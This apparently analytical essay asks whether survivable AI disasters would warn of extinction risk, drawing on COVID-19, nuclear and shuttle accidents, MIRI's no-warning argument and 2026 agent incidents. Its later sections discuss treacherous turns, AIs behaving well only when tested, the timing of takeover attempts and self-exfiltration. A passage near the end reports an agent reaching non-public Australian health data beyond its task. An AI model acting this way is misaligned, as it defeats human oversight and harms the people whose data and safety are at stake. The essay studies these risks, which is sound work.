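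No disaster had prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that such a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

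Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government's account is harder to judge. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not made the order public. But neither side described any victims.

The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of serious flaws. The government had worried about people misusing the model for cyberattacks. The filter, the main technical remedy, was meant for that problem and would do little about an AI system that pursued its own aims.

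By then, two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, and in early July it announced a wide release after further government tests.

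This comes much closer to what the panel was asked to forecast, but it may not count either. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission, citing a 2 June executive order that rules out compulsory licensing. By the official's account, OpenAI had agreed to a request, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute describes its criterion as a directive that restricts release.

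Whatever the ruling, two government interventions nearly qualified within a month of the panel giving even odds of a restriction by 2030. Officials acted because of what the models could do, or what they feared people would do with them, without waiting for 50 deaths. Governments may therefore respond to much weaker signals than the disasters in these surveys, though in June they already understood the danger, and the restrictions lasted only weeks.

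## COVID-19, nuclear accidents and what people learn from disasters of different sizes

The US government intervened in June 2026 after reports of what AI models could do, although no one had died. The reassuring inference holds only if people would respond at least as well to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. No living person has experienced a disaster that large, so the evidence has to come from smaller ones, including a few in which hardly anyone died.

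### How large a tenth of humanity is

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | 22–27 million | about 0.3% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 1–5.4% |
| Second World War | roughly 60–85 million | 2.6–3.7% |
| Black Death, 1346–1353, Europe only | about 50 million | perhaps 12% |
| AI catastrophe | over 800 million | over 10% |

The lower COVID-19 figure, 22.1 million, comes from the World Health Organization's yearly report, *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026). The higher one is *The Economist*'s estimate, which Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) uses. Both count excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, so they include people who died because hospitals were full. For 2020 and 2021 alone, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population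 estimates* gives 15.9 million, which is within the range of other estimates.

Older death tolls are much less certain. For the 1918 influenza, Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) collects estimates that differ almost sixfold. Official records for Japan implied at most 481,000 deaths, but *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used population counts to estimate about 2 million. The war's range is the one historians usually give. The Black Death killed 50–60% of Europeans, and nobody has a full count for Asia and Africa. The 12% is based on a world population of about 400 million, which is also a rough estimate.

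An AI catastrophe would kill at least 30 times as many people as COVID-19. It would kill nearly twice the share of humanity that the 1918 flu did, even by the highest estimate, and only the Black Death is comparable in scale.

History offers some support for expecting smaller disasters first. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about two a century. Frequency is inversely proportional to severity, so events that kill at least 10% should happen about once in five centuries. If AI disasters followed the same rule, the first to kill at least 1% of humanity would have a one-in-ten chance of killing at least 10%.

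But the rule describes wars, famines and epidemics, and the analysis found no technology that had directly caused a disaster on this scale. The tournament's forecasters evidently expected AI to be different. If we extended the rule to extinction, extinction would be a tenth as likely as catastrophe, but in the AI experts' median forecasts it was a quarter as likely.

### What COVID-19 changed

COVID-19 is the best modern test of whether people learn from a global disaster. Epidemiologists had warned of such a pandemic for decades, and almost everyone noticed when it came.

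People learned from COVID-19. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) reports that more than 110 countries have improved their ability to track dangerous pathogens through genetic sequencing. A new Pandemic Fund has given out over $1.2 billion and helped to raise another $11 billion for projects in 98 countries. Stronger international health regulations came into force in September 2025. Health workers have also contained recent outbreaks of Ebola and the related Marburg virus in a fraction of the time they once needed. That improvement is partly due to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, which killed about 11,000 people and led to a working vaccine before COVID-19 existed.

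The main legal reform is still unfinished. Governments adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). Countries cannot sign it until they all agree on an annex under which they would quickly share samples and genetic data from new pathogens, and everyone would get fair access to the resulting vaccines. In May 2026, WHO (2026) announced that negotiators needed more time. That September, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported the worries of one of the agreement's architects. By November the target was May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If governments meet it, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after the emergency began, and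 they will still have to ratify it.

WHO's answer to whether the world is better prepared is "yes and no". The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body set up by WHO and the World Bank, is more pessimistic. Its *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concludes that a decade of investment has not kept up with the growing risk. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poor countries that needed them, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The board's press release says the world is "not safer", while its full report, as quoted by Scientific American, uses the slightly milder "not yet meaningfully safer".

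The two assessments are compatible. Countries have better tools than in 2019, but the board says that the world is more divided and indebted than it was a decade ago and that outbreaks are becoming more frequent. A 2020 prediction that 22 million deaths would make pandemic prevention a lasting priority would have been largely wrong.

### The same difficulties after an AI disaster

Investigators still don't know where the virus came from. In June 2025, a panel of 27 experts advising WHO concluded that the weight of the evidence suggested a jump from animals. WHO (2025) still kept every hypothesis open, because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about the safety of the city's laboratories. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) instead presents a laboratory accident as the true origin. According to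 Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), that page replaced some government websites about COVID-19.

Nobody has identified the first person to catch COVID-19, and according to Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026), probably nobody will. In August 2026, a Senate committee split along party lines over whether to hold Anthony Fauci, the former top US infectious disease official, in contempt of Congress for refusing to answer questions about its origin.

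The 1918 influenza pandemic became known as "Spanish flu" because Spain was neutral in the First World War and its newspapers reported the disease freely, while the countries at war suppressed the news. The earliest recorded outbreak was in Kansas. An AI company that published its accidents while its competitors hid theirs could likewise be blamed for a problem that started elsewhere.

Attribution might be easier after an AI disaster than it was for COVID-19, because computers keep logs. But the logs would belong to a company or a government with as much reason to withhold them as China had to withhold evidence. Investigators who traced an engineered virus to a particular building would also still need to find out whether AI had helped to design it and whether a person had asked the AI to help.

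The pandemic, which killed 0.3% of humanity, also weakened the institutions that would have to act on its lessons. WHO, the main body for coordinating a response, lost its largest member when the United States left in January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) blames the organisation for declaring an emergency too late, praising China's response and failing to reform afterwards. Having lost much of its funding, WHO planned to cut about 2,300 jobs, a quarter of its workforce, according to TimesLIVE's *US exit from the WHO marks a new era in global health policy* (2026). Some of the American criticism may be fair, and direct agreements between countries may replace part of what WHO did. According to the monitoring board, Ebola and COVID-19 also damaged public trust in government.

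Most of the progress since COVID-19 has been in coping with outbreaks. Nearly all of the dozen or so achievements WHO lists help countries detect a pathogen, share samples, train staff or make vaccines. This is a reasonable priority for pandemics, because new pathogens will keep emerging whatever anyone does.

Some governments acted on possible causes of the pandemic. China banned the trade in wild land animals for food in February 2020, within weeks of the first reported cases. The United States took far longer to address the other suspected cause, risky pathogen research. An order of May 2025 gave officials 120 days to replace the rules on such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced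 the new policy almost fifteen months after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers experiments that enhance biological agents and is described in the policy as posing some of the greatest risks to national security. Infectious disease specialists warn in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the ban could leave the country less prepared.

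The United States had responded faster to much smaller incidents. In October 2014 it paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, a few months after government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and other pathogens without causing any deaths. The pause ended in 2017, so a quick response does not always last.

After an AI disaster, governments would also find it easier to agree on how to cope with disasters than on how to prevent them. They could stockpile medicines, harden computer networks and buy AI systems for defence without deciding who was to blame or asking any company to stop. These measures would save lives in another accident, but would do much less against a more capable AI that looked for ways around them.

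### Learning from accidents that killed almost nobody

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A control panel light went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They also misread other instruments, decided the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The plant's containment kept in nearly all of the radiation, and nobody died in the accident.

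President Carter appointed a commission within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident. Seven months after the accident, the commission reported its findings, blaming poor training, confusing control rooms and a regulator preoccupied with large pipe breaks. By the end of the year, the power companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could ruin all of them. The regulator changed its requirements for training, instruments and emergency plans.

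Investigators could learn this much because the operators were alive to interview, the instruments had kept records, and the damage was inside a building that engineers could later enter. The accident also contradicted the belief that a serious failure would begin with a large, obvious break. Public opposition to nuclear power grew too, but American utilities had already been cancelling reactor orders for several years, so the accident doesn't fully explain the industry's decline.

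An earlier, much less serious incident could have taught the same lesson. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the company that had built both reactors wrote memos asking for clearer instructions, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

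The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came close to killing a great many people but killed very few, one of them an American pilot whom Soviet forces shot down over Cuba. During the crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to send, translate and deliver. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

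These leaders learned quickly, even without knowing how great the danger had been, because they had personally expected a war and had the authority to act. American officials discovered only decades later that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons and that a Soviet submarine under pressure from US ships had carried a nuclear torpedo.

Soviet leaders also concluded that they had backed down because they had fewer missiles, and they spent the next decade catching up. The direct link made an accidental war less likely, but the build-up would have made any war worse. A frightening AI incident could persuade a government both to open talks with its rivals and to make sure it never again negotiated from a weaker position.

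These examples are a biased sample, because many harmless accidents change nothing and historians seldom write about them. The two cases show that people can learn from an accident without mass death, but we can't infer from them how often a small event is enough.

### The Challenger seals

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had first found damage to such seals after a flight in 1981, and they found it again in those joints after at least six more flights. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such low temperatures, but their managers overruled them.

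Every safe return had seemed to show that the seals could tolerate some damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to a fault that once alarmed them because nothing terrible has come of it so far.

Those flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that some engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successful flights was still 79%. If the managers were right, it was almost 100%. The shuttle's clean record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.3. A failure on any given flight was a thousand times as likely under the engineers' estimate, so the loss of the shuttle on the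 25th flight should have settled the argument.

NASA, the US space agency, stopped flying shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint. It learned the general lesson much less well. Pieces of insulating foam had been striking shuttles for years, and the agency treated this as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia and the deaths of another seven astronauts.

An organisation can thus get many small warnings, fail to change until a disaster happens, and then learn only how to prevent that particular disaster. AI developers who see a hundred minor failures and no serious harm will be similarly tempted to treat the failures as routine. The AI case looks worse in one respect, because NASA could improve after each of the two crews it lost, whereas nobody could improve after an extinction.

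### What the survivors could do

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity could make extinction less likely by stopping AI development, even if nobody learned anything from it. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines that a single Dutch company makes. A war that destroyed those factories could set AI back by years.

However, the death toll would be a poor guide to whether this happened. A war over Taiwan might halt chip production while killing far fewer than 800 million people. A pandemic that killed one person in ten everywhere might leave all the factories intact but short of staff. Existing data centres would also keep running as long as they had power and repairs. When COVID-19 helped to cause a worldwide chip shortage, governments responded by subsidising more factories, and the United States committed about $52 billion in 2022.

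A ban on advanced AI is also possible, and it could be very popular after deaths on this scale. Governments would have to agree that AI was to blame, keep enough control of their territory to enforce the ban, and trust their rivals to enforce it too. Each would be harder then than it is now.

A commenter in the online discussion *AI-Caused Extinction Ingredients* argues that one disaster could make others more likely. Damage makes people desperate, desperation leads to war and arms races, and developers in an arms race cut corners on safety. Each disaster also leaves civilisation less able to survive the next. The commenter gives no probabilities for these links, but there are historical examples of several.

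According to the analysis of historical catastrophes, the worst epidemics struck populations that famine had already weakened. In the Americas, disease, war and enslavement after 1492 killed about 48 million of an estimated 54 million people in little over a century. The survivors knew who had arrived and what had followed, but in most places they no longer had the numbers or the institutions to drive the newcomers out. The depopulation of the Americas is the closest precedent for the near-extinctions that also fall inside the gap between catastrophe and extinction forecasts.

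The history of arms races is hardly more encouraging. The First World War killed about 1% of humanity and led to the League of Nations, which was meant to prevent another such war. Twenty years later a deadlier one began. The Second World War led to the United Nations, but also to the atomic bomb, which the Allies built because they feared that Germany would build one first. In 1946 the great powers discussed putting nuclear technology under international control but failed to agree, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

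However, societies can keep working after losses far above the tournament's threshold. Europe lost half its people to the Black Death, yet its cities, courts and churches continued. In 1377, within thirty years of the plague's arrival, the port of Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) began requiring travellers from infected places to wait in isolation before entering. This helped even though the port's officials did not know that bacteria caused the plague.

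Quarantine worked, to the extent that it did, because the plague could not study the rules and adapt to them, as an AI might. Ragusa also had decades to experiment and could act alone. Survivors of an AI catastrophe would need several governments to act together, perhaps within a few years. The record after COVID-19 and both world wars suggests that a huge disaster usually leads governments to negotiate, but much less reliably leads them to restrain themselves.

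### Deaths and information

An event supports one belief over another to the extent that it was more likely if the first belief is true than if the second is. The number of deaths affects the strength of that evidence only when the two beliefs predict different death tolls.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will tend to seize power from people. A terrorist then uses an obedient AI to make a virus that kills 100 million people. If that attack was equally likely whether or not AI tends to seize power, the estimate should stay at 20%. Suppose instead that an AI copies itself out of a company's computers and resists being shut down, but harms nobody. If that was 20 times as likely in a world where AI tends to seize power as in one where it doesn't, the estimate should rise to 83%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how people can learn far more about this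 risk from an event that harms nobody than from one that kills millions.

A high death toll does provide some information in itself. It would refute anyone who thought AI could never do harm on that scale, and it would be harder to dismiss as a fluke. It would also draw attention and money to the investigation. Past some point, though, more deaths would hinder the investigation, because fewer witnesses would survive, records would be lost and officials would have more urgent work.

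Plague and cholera illustrate the difference. The Black Death killed about 50 million Europeans, and scientists did not identify the bacterium until 1894. In London in 1854, the physician John Snow linked cholera to contaminated water using ordinary death records, including those of several hundred people who had lived near one pump. The outbreak was limited, the records were reliable, and the city was still functioning.

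People therefore do not always learn more from deadlier events. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would prove that AI can be involved in killing on that scale. But a far smaller event, with a clear cause and people left to investigate it, could reveal more about whether AI would go on to kill everyone.

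## The argument that a superintelligent AI would give no warning

People would learn more about extinction from a failed AI takeover attempt than from any other event they could survive. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubt that the most dangerous systems will ever try and fail. On the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last second.

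When they ask whether there will be warning shots, they answer "Maybe". But they think any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much less capable system, which gives everyone an excuse to dismiss it. If the bioweapon terrorist they imagine had to trick the AI into helping, the developer could reply that the trick worked only because the AI was too stupid to see through it, and that the solution is a more intelligent AI.

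*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the idea with King Lear, whose two elder daughters flatter him while he decides how to divide his kingdom. AI researchers call the equivalent in AI a "treacherous turn". A system with aims its developers would reject behaves well for as long as they can modify it or switch it off, because revealing its aims early would stop it from achieving them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) includes a scenario in which an AI helps a company with its research and attempts a takeover only when it has enough resources and influence to be confident of winning. The paper places the best time to intervene much earlier, before AI-driven research starts to accelerate AI progress.

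### What the argument assumes

To give no warning, the AI has to be patient. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a possibly immortal system could spend years or decades gathering resources and influence before doing anything openly hostile. Besides being intelligent, the AI must care about the distant future and expect its aims to survive each round of retraining. It must also judge its own chances well, since an AI that deceives people skilfully but overestimates its strength would attack too soon.

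If AI systems learn to hide their intentions and judge their chances before they learn to overpower people, their first serious attempt to take over could succeed without warning, even if all their abilities improve gradually.

The AI also needs a large enough lead over its rivals to be able to wait. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) discusses the point at which AIs gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. One AI might have this advantage alone, or several might have it if they work together. But if other AIs are nearly as capable and have different aims, one of them might take over first, or help people expose the AI that is waiting.

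Finally, the argument works only if AI progresses quickly from systems whose attempts would fail to systems whose attempts would succeed, or if all the systems in between hold back. Suppose a new leading model appears every four months. If AI takes two years to go from "could do serious damage but would lose" to "would win", about six models will fall in that range, and any of them could make a failed attempt. If it takes a month, probably no model will fall in that range.

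Gradual progress doesn't guarantee much time to respond. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates this with the German invasion of France in 1940. French commanders expected the German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes, which would give them time to move troops there. The Germans came through one battalion after another, so the French could watch the attack develop, but they had no time to rebuild their defences before the next battalion arrived. The analogy shows that a continuous process can still be too fast to respond to, but not how fast AI will develop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control.

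### One process or two

If all these assumptions hold, the gap between the catastrophe and extinction forecasts is little reason for reassurance. The survivable catastrophes would come from weak systems and from people misusing them, while extinction would come from a strong system acting on its own. In this two-process model, survivable catastrophes can be very common without any of them giving warning of extinction. People could investigate a hundred accidents in power grids and hospitals, learn something from each, and still be unprepared for a takeover, because a different kind of system would carry it out.

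In a one-process model, the same kind of failure causes disasters of every size. How bad each one gets depends on factors like how many computers the AI controls and how soon somebody notices. Historical catastrophes roughly fit this model, since those that kill ten times as many people are about ten times as rare. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, people would probably see many smaller ones with the same cause before the worst one.

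The 2026 expert panel's forecasts don't fit the historical rule. The experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Even if every such event killed at least 50 people, the chance of one killing over 800 million would be below one in ten million under the rule. The panel's median forecast for an event that deadly was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For a single process to produce both the 62% and those figures, a tenfold increase in deaths would have to make a disaster only 1.5 to 1.9 times as rare.

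So the panel may expect AI disasters to grow very easily, or it may expect the worst ones to be a separate kind of event. A separate kind seems more likely, because a train crash can't grow into 800 million deaths. But that event could be an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, so the forecasts don't show that the panel expects a takeover without warning.

Some observations would help to tell the two models apart:

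| Observation | One process | Two processes |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover attempts that do moderate damage and fail | Several, of increasing size | None, or only by weak systems |
| Causes of the larger disasters | The same faults that caused the small ones | Different from the causes of small ones |
| Behaviour of capable AIs that believe nobody is watching | Much the same as when people watch | Worse than when people watch |

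A failed takeover attempt by one of the most capable systems would be strong evidence against MIRI's view. Years without an attempt would be much weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks three worlds are equally likely: a safe world in which AI never attempts a takeover, a world in which early attempts fail in public, and an ambush world in which the first attempt succeeds. Ten years then pass with no attempt. This was certain in the safe world, 95% likely in the ambush world and 40% likely in the world of public failures. She should now put the chance of the safe world at 43%, the ambush world at 40% and the world of public failures at 17%. She is slightly more optimistic overall, but she also thinks an ambush is more likely than she did before.

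### MIRI's conditions for a useful warning

Even if a superintelligence gives no warning, a disaster with a weaker AI could persuade governments to stop building stronger ones. MIRI's 2026 analysis of warning shots tests several kinds of event against its eight conditions for an effective response. It leaves out whether a suitable policy is ready, because that depends mostly on the people preparing it.

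The table summarises the paper's reasoning on the other seven conditions for two kinds of event. A visceral event is one that makes a strong impression. People need only attribute the event to AI, whether or not AI was responsible.

| Condition | Pandemic created with AI's help | AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible with present systems | Plausible, though defenders may also use AI |
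| Timely | Doubtful, as it could leave society too busy to act | Plausible, since AI agents already carry out cyberattacks |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful if attacks get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if the harm or the AI's role is exceptional |
| Attributed to AI | Difficult | Fairly easy |
| Backlash against AI development | Unlikely | More likely to become a demand for AI defences |

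The main difficulty with a pandemic is proving that AI was involved. An engineered virus might carry no sign of AI's role. Investigators could search AI companies' records for incriminating conversations, but some companies don't keep conversations, and others may keep only those that their safety systems flag. A safety system that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to flag the conversation. A careful attacker could divide the work among several accounts and models, or avoid closely monitored models.

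MIRI expects little backlash even with proof. Doctors and scientists would probably use AI to fight the disease, and AI developers could present the pandemic as a reason to build better medical AI faster.

An attack on infrastructure would be easier to trace. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of the attackers' code changes was a clear sign that they were using AI. Such attacks can also make a strong impression. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was more sophisticated but made much less of an impression outside the security world. MIRI infers that the impression an attack makes depends more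 on how much it disrupts daily life than on how sophisticated it is.

People have come to expect cyberattacks, so if each is only slightly worse than the last, there may be no moment when everyone notices that something has changed. Governments may also conclude that they need better AI to defend themselves. If a hostile country launched the attack, the public would probably direct its anger at that country.

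MIRI concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will lead to an adequate response, and that people should act without waiting for one. Its two examples support acting without waiting better than they support the prediction that no warning shot will be enough. If a typical event had a 70% chance of meeting each of the seven conditions, independently, it would have only an 8% chance of meeting all of them. With twelve independent kinds of event, the chance that at least one would meet all seven is 64%. MIRI lists more than a dozen other possible warnings that it has not yet analysed, including catching an AI while it copies itself out of its developer's computers.

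The true figure could be well below 64%, because the same obstacles would recur. A public that wants AI defences after a cyberattack will probably want them after a pandemic too. Competition between developers would also recur. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a limited disaster barely changes the race because it harms a developer equally whether it leads or follows, so the harm cancels out when the developer compares the two.

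Governments can also respond forcefully to an event that has little to do with what they want to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, carried out by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Similarly, a small disaster caused by a weak AI might lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one, even if developers argued, perhaps correctly, that the disaster was irrelevant. This weakens the claim that disasters with weaker systems won't help.

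Soares had been more pessimistic in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). He had advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. If governments could not agree after COVID-19 to ban the riskiest virus research, which few people profited from, he saw little hope that they would restrain AI, which many people profit from. Readers of the post objected that one failure proves little, and that governments had responded more effectively to the Y2K bug and to the problem of securing Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Another reader recalled a finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. That finding supports Soares's pessimism, since governments and companies want advanced AI very much.

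### AIs that strike too early

Some critics of the no-warning argument think AI systems will fail in public because there will be many of them and some will judge badly. They expect the first attack to come from the most overconfident system, so the average system's good judgement wouldn't prevent it.

Suppose a hundred AIs secretly plan to take over, and each estimates how many years it needs to prepare. They actually need ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. On average, the most overconfident AI will attack after about five years, when it is only half prepared. With three AIs, the first attack will come after about eight years.

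This result depends on the AIs making different mistakes. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may all overestimate themselves by the same amount. If the hundred AIs share nine tenths of the variance in their errors, the first attack comes after about 8.4 years on average, slightly later than with three independent AIs. A cautious AI could also allow for its own uncertainty and wait until it was almost certain to win. If one system improves from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, overconfident AIs may not have time to attack first.

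Developers often replace their models, so an AI may also attack early because it expects to be retrained or switched off before its odds improve. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over today and would have a 50% chance in a year. If there is an even chance that its developer will replace it first, waiting gives it a 25% chance of success, which is better than attacking now. If replacement is 95% certain, waiting gives it only a 2.5% chance, and attacking now is the better choice.

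*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives a more general result. In its model, an AI with the wrong aims will almost always find it best to confront people at some point, provided it faces some risk of shutdown and would lose only a finite amount from a confrontation. The AI might do this early or wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how fear could bring the confrontation forward. People would worry that AI was about to gain the upper hand, AI would expect that they might shut it down, and each side would then have a reason to act first.

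Early attacks are therefore a real possibility, and MIRI's argument seems too confident if it implies that people will see no failed attempts by any AI. But an AI with a 5% chance of success may do better by cooperating, particularly if cooperation would achieve some of its aims or it expects its successor to share them.

An AI with modest aims might also embezzle a company's money or sabotage a competitor without attempting a takeover, just as people lie and steal without planning to rule the world. Such failures seem more likely than a failed takeover, because the AI needs to fool only a few people for a short time. It is less clear whether they would help, since developers might remove each kind of misbehaviour they can see until the only misaligned systems left are the patient ones. The earlier failures would then have warned only those people who concluded that some systems were hiding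 the same tendencies.

### Preparing for partial signals

People can prepare to learn from signals that fall short of a disaster. Carlsmith argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that we can learn from failures that don't end in existential catastrophe, for example by catching AIs that try to take over. He also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar but lower-stakes situations.

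Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from the moon programme. After a fire killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 during a test in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaky cooling line. They could do this because they understood every component. Six of NASA's seven later moon-landing missions succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

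Measurements don't help much without such an understanding. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the submersible Titan, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its owner, OceanGate, fitted the hull with sensors meant to warn of a failure. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull's strain. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. Several more dives went well, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

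AI researchers also face a problem that OceanGate did not, because an AI, unlike a hull, may be able to tell when it is being tested. It may then behave well during the test but remain just as likely to misbehave afterwards. A fall in detected misbehaviour could therefore mean either that the systems have become safer or that they have become better at recognising tests.

Carlsmith's reply is still good where the practice situation resembles the real one. For example, researchers can test whether a monitoring system catches an AI instructed to deceive it, and improve the system before they rely on it. But they can't give an AI a real opportunity to overpower humanity and see what it does, so they have to assume that its behaviour in the tests would carry over.

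Preparing for warning shots is also less controversial than the dispute suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares object to relying on them or postponing action until one arrives, but they say that anyone who hopes to use them must prepare now.

### Is the idea of a warning shot circular?

Gwern objects that if a warning shot is whatever convinces people, those who promise to worry after one can wait indefinitely. He thinks that in practice they will rarely worry, because an early attempt at deception or escape will look "amateurish, incompetent, and perhaps even adorable". People laugh when a small child threatens to kill them because they know that the child can't do it and will almost certainly grow out of it, but they have no such assurance about AI.

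In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how people may become harder to convince over time. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying one of the company's AI systems was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it. When a more capable system later gives better grounds for the same alarm, people have already learned to ignore it.

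However, an event whose significance depends on interpretation can still change what people do. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew about Soviet scientific progress, but the launch made them see what that progress meant, and by 1959 the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. Gwern would say that Sputnik's effect came from the conclusion people drew, but historians can still measure that effect.

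The circularity matters most when people forecast warning shots or promise to act on them. A reader of Soares's 2022 post set up a prediction market on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, and it stood at 7%. The question is measurable, but it defines the event by the reaction, so it can't help anyone recognise a warning before others do.

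Governments and developers could avoid the problem by specifying the event and the response in advance. For example, a developer might promise to stop training larger models if one of its systems copies itself to an outside computer without permission, and to resume only when independent investigators have explained why it did so. Outsiders could then check whether the event happened and whether the developer kept its promise, even if they disagreed about how frightening the event was.

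Such a promise would still be vulnerable to the Lemoine effect. The first case might be a weak system copying a few harmless files after a confusing instruction, and the developer would be tempted to say it had meant a different kind of copying.

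## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the responses to them

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, repeatedly broke into or misused computer systems that nobody had asked them to touch. Nobody died, and no incident came close to any forecaster's threshold, not even the 2026 panel's 50 deaths. The incidents still count as warning shots in the wide sense if they made people take the larger risk more seriously, and we can check how developers and governments responded.

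### A research task in Australia

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on Australia's national health insurance. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another agency before it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

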